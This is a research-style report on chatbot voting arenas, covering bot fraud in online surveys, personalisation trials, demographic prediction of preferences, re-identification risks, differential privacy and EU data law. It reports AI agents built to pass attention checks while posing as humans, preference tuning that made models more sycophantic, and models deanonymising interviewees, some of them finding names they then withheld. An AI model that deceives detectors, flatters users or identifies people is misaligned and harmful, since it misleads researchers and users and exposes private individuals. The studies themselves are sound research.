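Mercer's survey also shows that weighting may not correct a skewed sample, and that an accurate overall result does not prove the individual answers are sound. Pew weighted the answers by age, gender, education, ethnicity and region, and found Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each in the 2024 election, close to the real result of 50% to 48% for Trump. Removing the people caught by the traps put Harris 3 points ahead. The genuine respondents favoured Harris even after weighting, but the bogus ones had hidden this by disproportionately saying they had voted for Trump, perhaps because he won.

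### Are the voters people?

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. The agent also gave answers that fitted an invented profile. It named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when the profile included a postgraduate degree, compared with 30% when the profile included less than a high-school education. Checking whether a person's answers match their stated education would not catch an agent like this.

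Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a survey is easier than keeping a paid account. Managed panels follow people over time and look for suspicious devices and patterns across accounts. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound, and Westwood did not test whether the agent could stay on a panel without being caught.

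Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but few people. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed, which was not significantly different from the in-person group. On Qualtrics' panel 20% failed, and on MTurk 41% did. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text.

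One AI agent whose designer knew the tests in advance was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Cheating this way lost money, though falling AI prices could change that.

People can also use AI for part of a task. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 submissions to a research platform. AI had helped with only 1% of submissions, and 5% of workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. The workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly and had agreed to share their histories, and people who agree to this may cheat less than others. Half of the assisted submissions involved choosing from a limited set of responses, as voting between two answers does, and the platform's detector for AI-written text did not cover them.

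If young and old voters both ask ChatGPT which answer is better, their votes will reflect ChatGPT's preferences and the two groups will look more alike. AI agents playing 70-year-olds might instead exaggerate the difference between the groups. Pew Research Center warns that AI imitations of survey respondents tend to stereotype groups.

### Checks and what they cost

Scale AI limits each verified person to one account, which makes it harder to vote repeatedly under different names. Prolific checks identity documents and, according to its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, refunds researchers twice the cost of any submission its bot checks flag as coming from an AI agent. The guarantee doesn't cover people who paste answers from a chatbot. YouGov says identity checks and better duplicate detection have cut the share of its UK panel that fails its tests to under 1%.

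An identity document can confirm someone's age, but not their politics or how carefully they vote on answers. Some professions have public registers, which let MedArena check its doctors, but most do not.

Asking people to identify themselves creates a privacy risk and can also drive away genuine respondents. Mercer asked respondents for their name and address so that Pew could look them up in a database of voters. Half refused, and Pew could not match many of the others, which left 36% of the sample. The remaining data were worse, because most of the people who refused were genuine respondents who valued their privacy. Only 3% of those who refused answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, a sign of careless answering, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

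**Repeating the profile questions** is a cheaper check. In *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020), people recruited through Prolific had to state their age, gender, education and employment again, without being told which answers had qualified them. Those whose answers did not match their profile could not take part. This catches people who have forgotten what they claimed, but not those who lie consistently. It can also exclude honest people whose profiles are out of date, such as someone who has just finished a degree.

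Repeated profile questions can also show how much wrong answers have shrunk a group difference. If an attribute has two values and people give the wrong one 20% of the time, independently each time, their two answers will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. From that disagreement, an analyst can infer the 20% error rate and correct an observed gap of 6 points to 6/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 10 points. If people repeat the same lie, their answers will disagree less often and the correction will be too small.

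Attention checks improve the data but shrink the sample. On average, people in Mercer's survey were 7 points more likely to choose an option when it came first than when the order was reversed. Trap questions reduced this to 3 points by removing 18% of the sample. A commercial screening service reduced it to 4 points but rejected nearly half. *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds* (2024) lost an even larger share, as only 2,196 of the 5,154 people it recruited passed its checks.

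Badly designed checks also reject honest people. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues discarded several checks because more than 16% of the people tested in person failed them. An arena could check voters with a pair of answers in which one is plainly about a different question, since a careful voter of any age or education should reject that answer.

A site can also show people the same pair of answers twice, some weeks apart. The answers should swap sides the second time, or someone who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent. Researchers voting on SciArena gave the same verdict 94% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from someone choosing at random. If careful voters on another site were as consistent as those researchers, an overall rate of 85% would suggest that about 20% of voters were choosing at random.

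Each repeated pair uses a vote that could have gone to a new comparison, and most arena visitors don't vote often enough to see a pair again. Repeating pairs also doesn't distinguish carelessness from a real change of mind, and an AI agent could easily pass the check.

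## How well does a profile predict what one person will prefer?

Suppose 55% of people under 40 prefer model A to model B, 45% of older people do, and the two groups are the same size. If you guessed A for every younger person and B for every older one, you would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A 10-point gap is large by the standards of HUMAINE or SEAL Showdown, but it adds only five correct guesses per hundred.

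A difference between groups may not help predict what one person will prefer if both groups lean the same way. If 70% of younger people and 60% of older people prefer A, the best guess is A for everybody. If the two groups are the same size, that guess is right 65% of the time, whether or not the guesser knows anyone's age.

The same point can be put in terms of *variance explained*, the share of the variation between people that a profile attribute accounts for. In the first example, each group is 5 points away from an even split, so age explains

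0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1%

of the variation in which model people prefer. The other 99% is between people of the same age group. The typical age effect of 3 or 4 points, estimated earlier from the rank shifts that Petrova and colleagues found, would make a guess right only 53% or 54% of the time.

If one model satisfies five more older people in every hundred than another does, that difference is a poor basis for deciding what any one of them wants. A company choosing one model for a million older customers could still use it, because it amounts to 50,000 more satisfied people.

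### PRISM-X: testing personalised models on the people they were built for

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back people who had rated answers for PRISM in 2023 and asked them to try models trained on those ratings. The 530 who took part in September 2025 were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The **untuned** model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta lets anyone download. It had Meta's usual training but had learned nothing from PRISM.
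- The **pooled** model was the same one after further training, by direct preference optimisation, on all PRISM participants' ratings together.
- The **individually tuned** model learned from the same ratings, but the training also produced a separate code for each person, equivalent to ten invented words placed in front of their request.
- The **prompted** model had no extra training. It received a written description of the participant along with each request.

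Participants wrote an opening message for each of PRISM's three kinds of conversation and for a new kind, about their emotional wellbeing. They picked their favourite of four models' replies, talked to all four models for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated the models.

| Model | Favourite opening reply | Wins against the untuned model after the conversation | Rating compared with the untuned model (out of 100) |
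|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | 59% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 58% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 43% | -3.6 |

Training on PRISM's ratings clearly helped, even on emotional wellbeing, but fitting the model to the individual added very little. The individually fitted model's lead over the pooled model in opening replies had borderline statistical significance (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). After the full conversations, participants ranked it above the pooled model 51% of the time, with an uncertainty interval of 49% to 53%. Their ratings of the two models differed significantly, but by only 1.5 points out of 100.

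Even this small gap may come partly from differences in how the two models were trained, rather than entirely from a better fit to the person. Giving some participants a model tuned to a stranger would show how much the personal code matters.

Personal tuning may have gained so little for several reasons. People may mostly want the same things from a chatbot. PRISM also supplied only about 45 ratings per person, from five or six conversations, and the answers people chose between were often alike. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model could respond to the request itself. If people who ask about a subject tend to want the same kind of answer, a model can learn to give it without any information about who is asking.

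Participants were also poor judges of whether a model had any information about them. They were more likely to call a reply personalised if it came from the pooled model, which had none, than from the prompted model, which had their profile. In 79% of trials, the reply they thought most personalised was also their favourite. People may therefore describe an answer as personal simply because they like it.

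### Longer replies and more flattery

Much of the difference between the four models was due to reply length. Opening replies averaged 355 characters for the two tuned models, 306 for the untuned model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a participant choosing a reply by 1.57.

The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter than the untuned model's. By a rough calculation, this would multiply its odds by 1.57^(-0.44), or 0.82. The actual figure was 0.80, so length could account for nearly all of its disadvantage. The tuned models' replies were 49 characters longer, which would multiply their odds by 1.25. The actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individually tuned one. Length therefore explains most of the pooled model's advantage but leaves the individually tuned model with some advantage, which agrees with Kirk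 and colleagues' more careful adjustment.

Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flattery and excessive agreement. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on behaving like a friend rather than a tool, and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers.

Participants gave higher ratings to answers that scored higher on any of the three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with one 4.88 points higher. The increase in sycophancy could therefore account for about 1 point of the tuned models' 4- to 6-point advantage. Sycophancy isn't specific to personalisation, because this comparison groups the pooled model with the individually tuned one.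 But it complicates the goal of predicting what someone will choose, since people may choose an answer that flatters them over one that would serve them better.

### Putting the profile in the prompt

The prompted model comes closest to what a service could do with a sign-up form. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of two kinds of description. One contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment status. The other added a summary, written by GPT-4o, of the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. They also varied the model, using either the 8-billion-parameter Llama or a 70-billion-parameter version. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.)

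Replies based on the full summary did not do detectably better than replies based on demographics alone. Participants chose the two about equally often, and rated the summary-based replies an estimated 0.9 points higher, with an interval from 3.7 points higher to 1.9 points lower. The paper also gives raw average ratings of 52 for demographics and 59 for the summary, which are hard to reconcile with that estimate.

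The larger model did worse than the smaller one, which brought the overall figure down to 17.7%. Converting the published odds to percentages allows a fairer comparison within the small model alone. Its opening reply was the favourite about 21% of the time with demographics and 18% with the summary, compared with 22.0% with no profile. These approximate figures suggest that adding someone's demographics to the prompt made little difference.

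Kirk and colleagues warn against generalizing this result to all prompting. Both models were small by current standards, and the researchers had not tried to find the best prompt wording. A stronger model might use a user's age when it matters and ignore it otherwise.

### Can a model play the part of the user?

Companies would save a lot of money if a language model could use a person's profile to predict which answers they would prefer. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play each participant, based on the participant's demographics, description of an ideal chatbot and account of their own values.

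GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read their four real conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations in their place. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants weren't perfectly consistent either. The model they ranked first was also the one they rated highest in 68.8% of trials, which gives a rough upper limit on accuracy.

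Going by the published odds, about a third of participants ranked the individually tuned model first. Always guessing that model, without reading any profiles, would therefore have matched the 32.3% achieved by the simulated users who held their own conversations.

Yet both kinds of simulation closely reproduced the overall results, except that one swapped the top two models. A simulation can match overall results by capturing tastes that most people share, such as a preference for longer replies, while still getting individuals wrong. A company that checked only the final ranking would miss those individual errors.

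The simulated users also had habits that real people didn't. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. The simulated users preferred general policy debates such as universal basic income, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. GPT-4o is now an old model and there are better ways to build simulated users, so newer ones may behave more like real people.

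### Dividing a judgement between the text, the person and the group

Researchers have more data on how people rate texts than on how they choose between chatbot answers. When many people rate many texts, an analyst can estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from the text, how much from the individual, and how much from the individual's demographics.

People's judgements of a text usually depend most on the text itself. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed whether people considered tweets sexist, a question on which one might expect men and women to differ. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8% of the variance, far less than the content of the tweets. In the opening example, 8% would correspond roughly to one group splitting 64 to 36 and the other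 36 to 64. That difference is larger than any of the typical group effects on votes, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Maurer and colleagues counted the effects that remained after their method shrank the weak ones. In a full dataset of hate-speech ratings, as in the offensiveness ratings described earlier, they found no overall effect of any rater characteristic. Of the 15 effects that remained, 11 were effects of text features, such as ethnic slurs. This count doesn't show how much variation each effect explains, but it is consistent with the tweet study.

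A person's past ratings predict their future ratings much better than their demographics do. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a program to predict how 5,002 people would rate the toxicity of social media comments, with a separate component for each person. They then added components for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. These did not significantly improve the predictions, and neither did components for random groups of the same sizes. For women's ratings, the accuracy score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones.

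That program already had examples of each person's ratings, so the result shows only that demographics added nothing beyond those examples. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for people whose ratings were left out of training. They used five sets of ratings from 2,614 people and trained a language model to predict each rating from the text plus either the rater's age, gender, race and education or an arbitrary identification number.

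For people who appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. For new people, neither helped noticeably. Demographics had mainly improved predictions for people with a unique combination of attributes. If only one rater was a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the program could use that description to identify her and learn her individual habits, rather than anything about Hispanic women in their forties.

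### Value profiles

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for a description of a person that would predict that person's ratings better than demographics do. A language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a short description of the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used this description to predict the person's other ratings.

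The researchers tested the method on people whose ratings they had not used for training. In the four larger datasets, past ratings were the best predictor. The written profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology predicted people's answers well.

One of these datasets, DICES, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Sorting its raters into just two groups, according to which of two value profiles fit them better, preserved 60% of the useful information. One profile described people who tolerate offensive language, and the other described people who react strongly to potential harm. When the researchers used four groups instead, each had a similar mix of demographic backgrounds, so asking raters for their demographic details would not have identified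 the groups.

These studies mostly concern judgements about text in general:

| Study | What people judged | Does it concern model answers? | What demographics contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Sexism in tweets | No | About 8% of the variance |
| Maurer and colleagues | Offensive and hateful comments | No | No overall effect in the two full datasets |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Toxicity of comments | No | Nothing significant beyond past ratings |
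| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Tweets, comments, emails and chatbot conversations | One dataset of five | Almost nothing for new people |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Opinions, morals, hate speech and chatbot answers | Two datasets of six | Little, except for political opinions |

PRISM is the only dataset in the table that records which of two model answers people preferred. Sorensen and colleagues had about 8,000 choices from it and consider the results too noisy to rely on.

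The rating studies probably overstate how well past behaviour would predict votes. Someone who rates everything harshly is easy to predict once a program has seen a few of their ratings, and much of the gap between the two DICES camps seems to come from this kind of strictness. Strictness doesn't help predict a vote between two answers, which may partly explain why personal history helped so much in the rating studies but so little in PRISM-X.

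### When a profile stands in for a person

A chatbot that relies on a profile will guess wrong about people whose preferences differ from those of most of their group. If it gives every older user a short, simple answer because most of them prefer one, a retired engineer who wants the details will get the wrong kind of answer every time. A chatbot that ignored age might also guess wrong, but its mistakes would not depend on the user's age.

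Language models can also exaggerate how much groups differ. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey answers with answers from models playing the respondents. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the simulated ones.

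Describing a person to a model may be most misleading on questions where most people agree, because the description may lead the model to predict disagreement where there is little. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to answer as a described person generally predicted survey answers better on questions that divided people than on questions where most gave the same answer, while models given no description did better on the questions where most people agreed.

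Both studies concern survey answers, so they don't show how a chatbot would change its replies to a real user. But a model that predicts people's opinions of banks from their politics alone could easily slant its answer to a question about savings accounts.

Sorensen and colleagues also object on moral grounds that people don't choose their age or where they were born, but can reflect on their values and change them. A written value profile also lets users see how the system describes them and correct it. The profile can still be wrong, because several different values could explain the same ratings.

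### What about new users?

The best argument for using a profile is that it might be better than nothing when someone has just signed up and the service has no history for them. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) accept that group averages can serve as a starting point, much as the overall average does in partial pooling.

Knowing which group a person belongs to can be little help in predicting what they will prefer. Suppose half of all users lean towards long answers and choose them 80% of the time, and the other half choose short answers 80% of the time. If 55% of people in one age group lean towards long answers, a service that knows only a new user's age group would guess "long" and be right 0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 20% = 53% of the time, compared with 50% if it knew nothing about the user.

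Now suppose the user has voted once. Guessing that they will choose the same length again is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Adding their age does not make the guess more accurate, because the best guess follows the vote even when their age points to a different length.

In practice, the service would learn less than this from a first vote, because the two answers would differ in more than length. The profile could also stay useful for longer on subjects the user hasn't yet raised. But the tests on new people by Orlikowski and Sorensen and their colleagues suggest that a profile is usually a weak starting point.

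Some attributes deserve more weight. If a user is a doctor, we can infer something about what they can understand and which mistakes they will notice. Political views predict political opinions. A service can also ask new users what they want. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions that the participants had written for an ideal chatbot almost two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although the share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%. People may agree too readily with what they wrote in the past, and 47% made some edits when invited to, but most of the edits were small.

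### Five days with a personalised chatbot

PRISM-X measured people's reactions to short conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reports a longer trial by Google DeepMind, in which 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group's chatbot had a profile based on a long questionnaire about personality, life events, hobbies and demographics. The second group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations. The third group's chatbot had no information about them at the start of each session.

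Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not detectably increase how useful or competent they found the chatbot, or how close they felt to it. All three measures rose over the five days in every group, including the one without personalisation. Without that group, researchers could easily have attributed the rise to the profile. They designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller benefits.

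After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may not welcome advice from a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon. But users of the chatbot with conversation summaries reacted in much the same way, even though it had no summaries to use on the first day. Both personalised chatbots had instructions on how to personalise their replies, which may have caused the reaction. For the group with profiles, the gap narrowed over the following days.

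The questionnaire profile may have had one benefit. After the five days, people whose chatbot used it were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people whose chatbot had no personal information. Akbulut and colleagues think a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire may seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person, though they didn't test this.

The five-day trial was too short to show whether people come to depend on a personalised chatbot, tire of it or change their tastes to match it. Participants also never compared personalised and ordinary replies side by side, so we don't know which they would have voted for.

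### Which information do people want a chatbot to use?

Kirk and colleagues asked the PRISM-X participants to rate six ways of personalising a chatbot on how useful each would be, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel with it. The table gives the average of the three ratings, calculated from the published estimates.

| Source of information | Acceptability (out of 100) |
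|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

People preferred deliberately telling the chatbot what they want. They saw chat history as fairly useful but felt it gave them less control. Demographics came fourth and were less welcome than users' own ratings, which predicted preferences best. In most of the rating studies, demographics predicted them least well. These figures may be higher than they would be among the general public, because everyone in the sample had returned for a second study and agreed to let the researchers link their answers to the first.

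## What are the privacy risks, and how can they be reduced?

A voting site with user profiles can hold each person's profile, votes and conversation text. Even after the site removes names, someone who obtains the data can sometimes work out whose it is. This is called *re-identification*, and it usually works by combining facts that reveal little on their own.

If a site records 60 ages, 100 professions, 6 levels of education and 50 countries, there are 60 × 100 × 6 × 50 = 1.8 million possible profiles, which is more than the 1.3 million users Yupp had. If those users were spread across the profiles at random, about half of them would have a unique profile. Real people cluster, so many 28-year-old software engineers in India would have identical profiles, but the profile of a 63-year-old vet with a doctorate in Iceland would probably be unique.

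### How few facts identify a person

Postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out most Americans. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known estimate, Latanya Sweeney's, that 87% of the US population has a unique combination of the three. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got 63%. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Their method also works on datasets that cover only part of the population, which weakens a common defence of releasing a sample, that a matching record might belong to someone else.

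A sign-up form with four questions collects far fewer than 15 attributes. Identifying the person behind a unique profile also requires a second source that includes their name, such as a professional networking page. But each extra question multiplies the number of possible profiles, and researchers studying group preferences have good reasons to ask more.

Votes could identify people too. Researchers once matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on a film website using a handful of films. But people seldom publish their opinions of chatbot answers, so there is little to match a vote with. Lermen and colleagues' results also suggest that tastes are weaker clues than biography. With 1% of its matches wrong, their system linked 45% of accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to the right LinkedIn profile, but matched only 2.8% of Reddit users across film-discussion communities.

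### What people reveal in their chats

Conversations reveal much more about users than votes do, so leaving a question off the form doesn't keep the answer out of the data. A user who leaves the profession question blank may later ask the chatbot to rewrite a letter to patients of a named clinic, or to explain the side effects of a drug they take. Language models can also infer someone's location, occupation and income from indirect clues in their writing, according to earlier studies cited in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026).

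The best evidence about real people comes from interviews rather than votes. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. Twenty-four seemed to discuss published work, and Li used widely available models with web search to link six of them to the specific work. Some of the six works were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the people in 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that they had identified nine. Wen and Li then examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

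Scientists are unusually easy to identify, because the interviewer asked them to describe a recent project and they publish their projects under their own names. The 3.4% figure is a better guide to professionals in general, but it is still uncertain. Anthropic released no list of participants to check the matches against, and a better search might have found more people. A chat history can also contain months of requests, while an interview is a single conversation. If 3.4% of a site's million users were identifiable, that would be 34,000 people.

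To test models against known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The strongest models named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models did so in 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only their training. Most chatbot users have less written about them online than these people did, so the rates for ordinary users would be lower. However, the models also rated their confidence in each guess, and in the six strongest set-ups, 89% to 97% of high-confidence guesses were correct. Someone looking for victims could focus on those guesses and waste little time on mistakes.

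Anyone who identifies a person from one conversation can link their name to everything else stored under the same account, including the ethnicity and politics given on the sign-up form. Li describes how this could hurt the interviewed scientists, because some had criticised colleagues and others had described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules.

### Coarser profiles and cleaner text

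The simplest safeguard is to record less detail. SEAL Showdown's published categories include five age groups, five education levels and six continents. Combined with 12 professions, these make 1,800 possible profiles, one-thousandth as many as in the opening example. A site with 1.3 million users would average about 720 people per profile.

Percentages for single attributes don't show how rare some combinations are. On Showdown, 7.4% of users are 55 or over, 5.1% finished their education at high school or earlier, and 2.1% live in Oceania. If these attributes were unrelated and the professions equally common, only about nine of 1.3 million users would have all three attributes and a given profession. Coarse categories can hide the exact age at which preferences change.

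Scale AI also uses automated classifiers to remove or mask names, contact details and other sensitive information, and researchers work only with the cleaned text. This removes the most obvious clues to a person's identity but leaves many others. Wen and Li masked the named people, organisations and places in a sample of interviews that models had already identified, and 85.3% of the interviews could still be identified by at least one of several models. This doesn't mean that masking fails for 85% of people, because the sample included only interviews already known to be vulnerable and a success by any one model counted.

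Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy. It would also make the data less useful for comparing groups. If it turned a nurse's request into a teacher's, an analyst who controlled for topic would assign the vote to the wrong topic.

Companies that run chatbots can instruct them not to identify anyone. In Wen and Li's tests, this instruction cut identification accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the replies that withheld the name, the model had retrieved it during its search. An attacker can also run a downloaded model without the instruction, and two of the five strongest set-ups used downloadable models.

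### Keeping profiles and chats apart

Analysts comparing groups rarely need to read conversations. To fit a Bradley-Terry model with group terms, they need to know which two models competed, which one won, the voter's group, and which votes came from the same person. A program can work out each request's topic and each answer's length in advance. The site can therefore keep the text in a separate database from the votes, replace names with different random codes in each, and withhold the key that links the codes from analysts. The term for this in European law is *pseudonymisation*. Someone who steals one database learns less, but anyone with the key can still link the records.

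*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), which Scale AI cites as a precedent for its own safeguards, kept messages and employment records further apart. OpenAI had the messages, and an outside vendor had the employment records, which were compiled from public sources. The researchers linked the two for about 130,000 users in a *data clean room*, a secure system that runs approved calculations without showing the researchers any individual's record. It gave results only for groups of at least 100 users. Programs sorted the messages by topic, so the researchers didn't read them.

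An arena could link votes to professions in the same way. This would protect voters' privacy from curious researchers and from readers of the results, but voters still wouldn't get to choose whether their data was linked. ChatGPT's users had not provided their job information for the study, and some might have objected to the match even if it was secure.

### Why a minimum group size is not enough

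Scale AI likewise analyses and reports only groups with at least 100 distinct users. Such an *aggregation threshold* stops a site from publishing one person's votes as a group result, but readers can still compare two groups that are nearly the same. In this invented example, each lawyer has voted once between models A and B.

| Published group | People | Votes for A | Win rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
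| All lawyers | 101 | 61 | 60.4% |
| Lawyers outside Malta | 100 | 60 | 60.0% |

Both groups pass the threshold. Subtracting one group's votes from the other's shows that the site's only Maltese lawyer voted for A. Rounding to whole percentages wouldn't hide this, because a vote for B would have made the first win rate 59.4%, which the site would have published as 59% instead of 60%.

Regularly updating published figures can reveal individual votes even when no category is unusual. If one nurse joins on Tuesday and nothing else changes, the difference between Monday's and Tuesday's figures for nurses reveals that person's vote.

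Few people would mind others knowing which chatbot answer they preferred, but sites also publish what groups ask about. The same subtraction could reveal that the Maltese lawyer had asked about depression. A threshold also fails when everyone in a group is alike. If all 100 members have asked about debt, the published figure reveals that each of them has.

A site can round its figures more coarsely, update them less often and refuse to publish results for groups with nearly the same members. But to be safe, it would have to anticipate every combination of published results that could reveal personal information, including combinations with facts that readers know from elsewhere.

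### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person can affect what a site publishes. The site adds random noise to each result, and a privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), controls how much. The noise must be large enough that, for every possible published result,

P(result, given the person's real vote) ≤ exp(ε) × P(result, given the opposite vote)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε at 1, changing one person's vote can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Someone who first thought the Maltese lawyer was equally likely to prefer A or B could become at most 73% sure of the lawyer's preference, even if they knew how all the other lawyers had voted.

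When each person votes once, changing one vote changes A's total by at most 1. The usual method then adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε votes, or about 1.4 votes when ε is 1. The table shows how much this noise changes a win rate near 50%, in percentage points.

| People in the group | Sampling error | Privacy noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
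| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

For a group of 100 people, the noise added to protect privacy hardly matters, because the sampling error from chance in who voted is much larger. For a group of ten, the noise is nearly as large as the sampling error. But detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes about 1,570 votes from each, and at that size the noise would be less than 0.1 points.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one person could contribute. If each person may cast up to 20 votes, the standard deviation of the noise rises to 28 votes, which is 28 percentage points for a group that has cast only 100. The site can avoid this by counting each person once, using the share of their votes that went to A. This also stops a few heavy voters from dominating their group.

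Each additional result reveals a little more about the voters, and the simplest way to keep track is to add up the ε values. Suppose a voter belongs to an age group, an ethnic group and a political group, and the site wants a total ε of 1. Each group's result then gets an ε of 1/3, which triples the noise for 100 people to 4.2 points. If the site published the same voters' results every week for a year with an ε of 1 each time, the total would reach 52, which gives almost no privacy guarantee. More careful accounting gives lower totals, but they still grow quickly with frequent updates.

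This noise protects only the published figures, so a thief could still steal the underlying database. Each person's device could randomise the vote before sending it, to limit what the site itself learns. With ε at 1, the device would send the real vote 73% of the time and the opposite vote 27%. An analyst can correct for the known share of reversed votes, but the error for a group of 100 people would rise from 5 points to about 11.

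### What EU law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, organisations must tell people why they are collecting personal data and may not then use it for an incompatible purpose. They must collect only the data they need for the stated purpose and delete it when they no longer need it.

Yupp told users that filling in a profile would give them a more personalised experience. Using those profiles to publish rankings by age group is a different purpose, but the GDPR generally treats statistics and scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if safeguards are in place. Selling individual profiles and votes to AI developers would be harder to justify on those grounds. The GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary is also a reason to ask for a birth year instead of a full birth date.

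Age, profession and education are ordinary personal data. Ethnicity, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation belong to *special categories*, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. For a voting site, the exception would usually be the person's explicit consent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can also belong to a special category if it reveals this information indirectly. A chat about the side effects of HIV medicine could therefore qualify even if the sign-up form has no question about health.

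The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. Whether data is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the cost and time required. Identifying an interviewee can take four minutes and cost less than 50 cents, so it is hard to call chat text anonymous just because the names have been removed. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. A table of votes and broad age bands might pass that test, but full conversations probably wouldn't.

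The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The GDPR changes are not yet law. Under one of them, data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's member states opposed this change. Their joint position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current definition of personal data.

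Two other proposals could affect voting sites more. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that the Commission would recognise AI development as a possible "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. Developers would still have to show that the processing was necessary and let people object. The Brussels Times's *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council also supports a principle-based definition of scientific research, with exemptions from some obligations. A company that publishes rankings might then argue that it is doing research. Negotiations on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its position. Its members have proposed many amendments, more than 1,000 of which the privacy group noyb analysed for its *Ranking* (2026).

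### Using sensitive data to look for bias

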